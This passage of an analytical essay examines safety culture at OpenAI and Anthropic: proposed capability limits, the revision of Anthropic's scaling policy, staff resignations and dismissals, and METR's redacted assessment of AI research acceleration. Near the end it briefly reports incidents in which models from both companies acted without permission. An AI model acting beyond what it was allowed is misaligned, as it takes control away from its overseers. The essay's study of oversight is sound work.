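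On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further by proposing that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They suggested tracking capability with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

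The proposal fits poorly with a belief that OpenAI can always correct failures afterwards, because a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. If Altman and Brockman mean it, at least two of the company's leaders do not take that belief for granted. So far, the proposal is a statement of values. It commits OpenAI to little until other labs agree, and the limits would rise over time. The first real test would come if OpenAI had a model ready that exceeded an agreed limit.

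On the public evidence, some people at OpenAI may well assume that they can fix any failure in time, but the company's leaders have argued and sometimes acted as if some failures could not be fixed in time. An interviewer could learn more by asking the people who approve launches which failures they could not correct afterwards. Those who find the question strange are probably relying on the assumption, while those who already have a list of such failures, and can stop a launch because of it, are not.

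### Three dismissals

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (The Straits Times, 2026).

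OpenAI did not say what the information was or who received it, and early coverage included no statement from the researchers. Joshua Achiam, who had been OpenAI's chief futurist until July, thought this was too little information to judge by. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he did not believe that safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but argued that whether such a drastic step was justified depends partly on the kind of information disclosed.

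If OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals show that it punishes people who take confidential information outside approved channels, but not that it punishes concern about safety. Testing the second claim would require knowing whether OpenAI also dismissed product staff for comparable breaches, and whether the three had first raised a concern internally without success.

Staff will draw their own lesson from the dismissals, whatever the managers intended. Even if the dismissals were fair, a safety researcher might now hesitate to speak frankly to an outside evaluator, which would be awkward for a company that has just promised to work with evaluators more.

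### Relying on people who left

Much of the evidence about OpenAI's culture comes from former employees, who are not a random sample, since satisfied employees have less reason to leave or to write essays. Some former employees also have interests of their own. Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, within weeks of resigning. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak was his alone. After his essay appeared, some online commenters demanded that people who resign for reasons of conscience disclose how much company stock they hold and have sold.

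Money can also keep people quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, was prepared to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign a promise never to criticize OpenAI. Other departing employees presumably signed. Current employees hold equity too, so their silence or praise is no more neutral than criticism from former employees.

The reasons people give for leaving are more reliable evidence than the number of departures. In August, Fortune (2024) listed OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's departure among those that Kokotajlo said had decimated the company's safety researchers. But Schulman, who also went to Anthropic, had said that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders were very committed to investing in alignment research. His statement directly contradicts Leike's, and both men were well placed to know.

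Leike and Robinson are more persuasive together than alone because they held different jobs and left more than two years apart, yet both complained that the push to launch products left too little room for safety. Robinson also called his former colleagues smart and hardworking and said they try to make good choices, so his essay seems less motivated by resentment. Still, both men worked on safety, so their testimony is good evidence of what some safety staff believed but weaker evidence of what the people building and selling the products took for granted.

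Those groups may well hold different assumptions. Product staff have seen many releases succeed, while safety staff look for ways the next one could fail. OpenAI has reorganized its safety teams so often that their members may share more history with safety researchers elsewhere than with other OpenAI staff. If the allegation against the three researchers is true, they may have seen the outside organization as part of their own professional community, while executives saw only a leak. An assessor would have to put Simon's questions about breaking rules to each group separately.

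## Anthropic: a safety policy under competition

Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy was a safety framework built on if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). It specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the later levels mostly undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

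Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It published both versions and its reasons, so the first two steps of the five-step procedure are easy.

### What Anthropic promised before and after

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without "measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

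Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

| | May 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | When it cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level | When it clearly leads with a highly capable model, or when all rivals with such models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker |
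| Security for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research | At minimum, protection against theft by state-level attackers | Ambitious security research; protection against the most capable states is a recommendation for the industry |
| Outside scrutiny | Key materials, published with sensitive parts removed | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review of some reports |

Anthropic says it wants to prepare for a close race against rivals with weak safeguards, but neither of the new conditions for delay covers that situation, so it may go ahead. If its case for doing so depends heavily on the risks that other companies already impose, it must compare itself with those companies in its risk report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve the report.

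Anthropic called this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the new version: its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, the US government had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety, and a single company might find the later safeguards impossible to achieve. It cited a report by the think tank RAND that judged the highest standard of security for AI models "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the missing levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

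These reasons support different changes. Unclear tests are a reason to rewrite the thresholds. A company that cannot meet a security standard could also stop, as the old policy required. Only the argument about competitors explains why Anthropic made its promise to delay depend on what other companies do.

The revision also makes the third step harder, because a company that changes a rule before it becomes burdensome never has to break it. Anthropic said it had hoped the RSP would force it to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and that this had worked for ASL-3, which it could implement at reasonable cost. So the rule held while it was manageable, and the company relaxed it when it expected the next stage to cost much more. This is the closest the documents come to showing a conflict. The changelog in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026)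 lists four updates after February's.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

The revision relies on a belief about Anthropic's place in the industry. On this view, powerful AI is coming whether or not any single company builds it, and the world will be safer if at least one leading developer is careful, because that developer can study the most capable models and influence what others do. It can do this only if it keeps building such models, so it should stay at the frontier even when it would prefer everyone to go more slowly.

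Some evidence supports the claim about influence. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, and the principles behind these policies helped inform laws in California, New York and the EU. A company with no frontier models might have had less effect. But the promise Anthropic first offered as an example applied whatever its rivals did. If its example is that influential, making the promise conditional could influence other companies too.

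A bigger weakness is that staff at any lab can make the same argument about themselves. They can't easily test it, since nobody can observe what would have happened if their company had stopped. A lab that follows the argument also does roughly what investors would want anyway. The argument could still be right, but a group could believe it for a long time without learning whether it is true.

Anthropic publishes this belief and gives reasons for it, so it is at least an espoused belief. It is also an assumption if people at the company no longer debate it.

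### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that neither of his employers was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

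Two people still working at Anthropic publicly supported parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. In his view, companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

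This matters more than another former employee's testimony would, because Hubinger and Marks had jobs to lose. A senior colleague publicly said that Coxon was right, so staff at Anthropic can evidently say that their work might kill everyone. Marks's remark about seniority also suggests that bad news reaches the company's leaders.

However, Hubinger and Marks agreed only that the danger was real and lacked a solution. In Nolan's account, neither said that Anthropic should give up its place at the frontier. Open debate about the risk could coexist with a settled view about what to do.

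One possible assumption, narrower than the published argument, is that Anthropic will be more responsible than whichever company would replace it. The argument for staying at the frontier depends on this belief, and many people probably joined Anthropic because they already held it. Coxon rejects it, so at least one insider had stopped taking it for granted by the time he left. The founders and senior researchers seem most likely to hold it, since they chose to start or lead a company on that basis. An interviewer could ask them what a rival would have to do to convince them that it was the safer company. If they listed concrete conditions, that would be evidence that they do not take the belief for granted.

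### Limits on military use

Anthropic has accepted serious consequences to keep some of its other limits. It sought assurances that the US government would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

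The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

Employees who watched their leaders hold out in this dispute with the Pentagon would have learned that the company keeps some limits even when a very powerful customer threatens it. That makes the dispute better evidence of Anthropic's culture than any sentence in the RSP. Commercial motives could have contributed, since a reputation for principle helps attract staff and some customers, but they don't easily explain a fight with such a powerful customer.

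Still, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and keep training its next model, whereas a pause under the old RSP could have let rivals overtake it. Both decisions make sense if Anthropic's leaders will accept large losses for their values as long as the company stays near the front.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic also let METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The company could decline individual requests, but METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. METR called the access "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

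A smaller review also counts in Anthropic's favor. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, under terms that let Anthropic veto or redact the text. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. One problem was a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and framing. In the August report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, as Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

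Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of that report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

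Anthropic's February policy set its threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

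The August public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the doubt that would have mattered most to a reader. Someone at Anthropic may have assumed the company had its own acceleration under control, or may have seen that "not yet" would cause less trouble. Drafts of the report with its internal reviewers' comments could show whether anyone objected to the wording.

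METR's main assessment went further than its review of the August report. Most of the team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

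Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full text, Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK office, refused. White (2026) told the committee in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and called the redactions "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

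The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, answered the same day, December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) wrote that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is hard to classify. Keeping research methods from rivals protects its business and may also keep the whole industry from accelerating. Confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee would be compatible with both purposes, but not with a third, avoiding scrutiny. The committee does not train AI models, so competitors would benefit only if somebody leaked the evidence.

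### Incentives without a hidden assumption

Competition could explain the change to the RSP even if no shared assumption was involved. Anthropic's leaders may have concluded that keeping the old promise would hurt the business too much. The company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion. The filing came four months after the revision, but the company needed money and customers well before it.

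Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) generally support this kind of explanation in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They studied disasters such as the *Challenger* explosion and Chernobyl, and argue that people knew of the hazards beforehand but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. In one of their examples, Boeing suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8 airliner because of business pressure. It told regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Employees at Anthropic who talk openly about extinction and keep building would fit the same general pattern.

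Coxon compared two companies whose staff think very differently about the danger, and said that neither was acting responsibly. If he is right, the difference in culture has affected conduct less than one would expect, perhaps because both companies face the same competitors. But this is one person's judgment, and the dispute with the Pentagon shows that Anthropic does not always give in to pressure.

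Kroll and colleagues also warn of symbolic compliance, in which people treat the steps of risk management as ends in themselves. Anthropic's risk reports could become an example. The company's chief executive and responsible scaling officer decide whether a report's assessment is adequate and what to do next, so a report matters only if it can change their minds. Inviting METR to criticize the reports is a good sign, because a company that wanted only the appearance of oversight would probably choose a gentler reviewer. It would be a better sign if Anthropic delayed a launch because of something in a report.

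Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety roles and a culture that accepts "curmudgeons", their word for relentlessly critical thinkers. But they argue that no practice can make AI safe on its own, because safety depends on the whole system of people, organizations and incentives. By that reasoning, Anthropic cannot create a safety culture by appointing an officer and publishing reports if the rewards for speed stay the same. Kroll and colleagues also reject the focus on hypothetical future catastrophes that motivates the RSP, although their points about organizations do not depend on that objection.

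In their account, incentives and culture are hard to separate because incentives shape a culture over time, and the culture then affects how people respond to incentives. A lab might race at first because it has to, then do well, and eventually take for granted that racing is the responsible choice.

### What would happen if rivals slowed down

The explanations predict different responses from Anthropic if every other leading lab adopted strong safeguards and could prove it. If competition explains the revision, Anthropic should slow down as much as necessary to match those safeguards, as it promised in an appendix to the February policy. If the main pressure is money, it would be reluctant to slow down even then, because shareholders would still want growth. If its leaders assume that no rival is as responsible as they are, they would welcome the other labs' measures in principle but keep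 finding them inadequate. The appendix leaves room for this, since Anthropic needs "strong evidence" about its competitors and has to rely on its own judgment when information is missing.

What Anthropic did with a large lead would be just as informative. It promised to delay then too, until it either could make a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk or no longer believed it had a significant lead. A company that races only to stop careless rivals from setting the pace has no need to race when they are far behind. If Anthropic kept going at full speed anyway, its published argument could not fully explain why.

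Neither situation has arisen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", and according to White he has since proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Jared Kaplan's reply to OpenAI's proposed limits included Anthropic's own perplexity figures and an offer to collaborate. All of this fits the competition explanation, but Anthropic has so far given up very little. Both companies did take steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission, though Nolan reported that both were also said to be working on more powerful models.

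Evidence about the past might be more informative than waiting for rivals to change. Anthropic's board had to approve the February revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so there may be a record of the alternatives they considered. If they discussed keeping the old promise and estimated what Anthropic would lose by pausing, incentives are probably enough to explain the revision. If nobody suggested pausing alone, or the others dismissed the idea with little discussion, there would be reason to suspect an underlying assumption.
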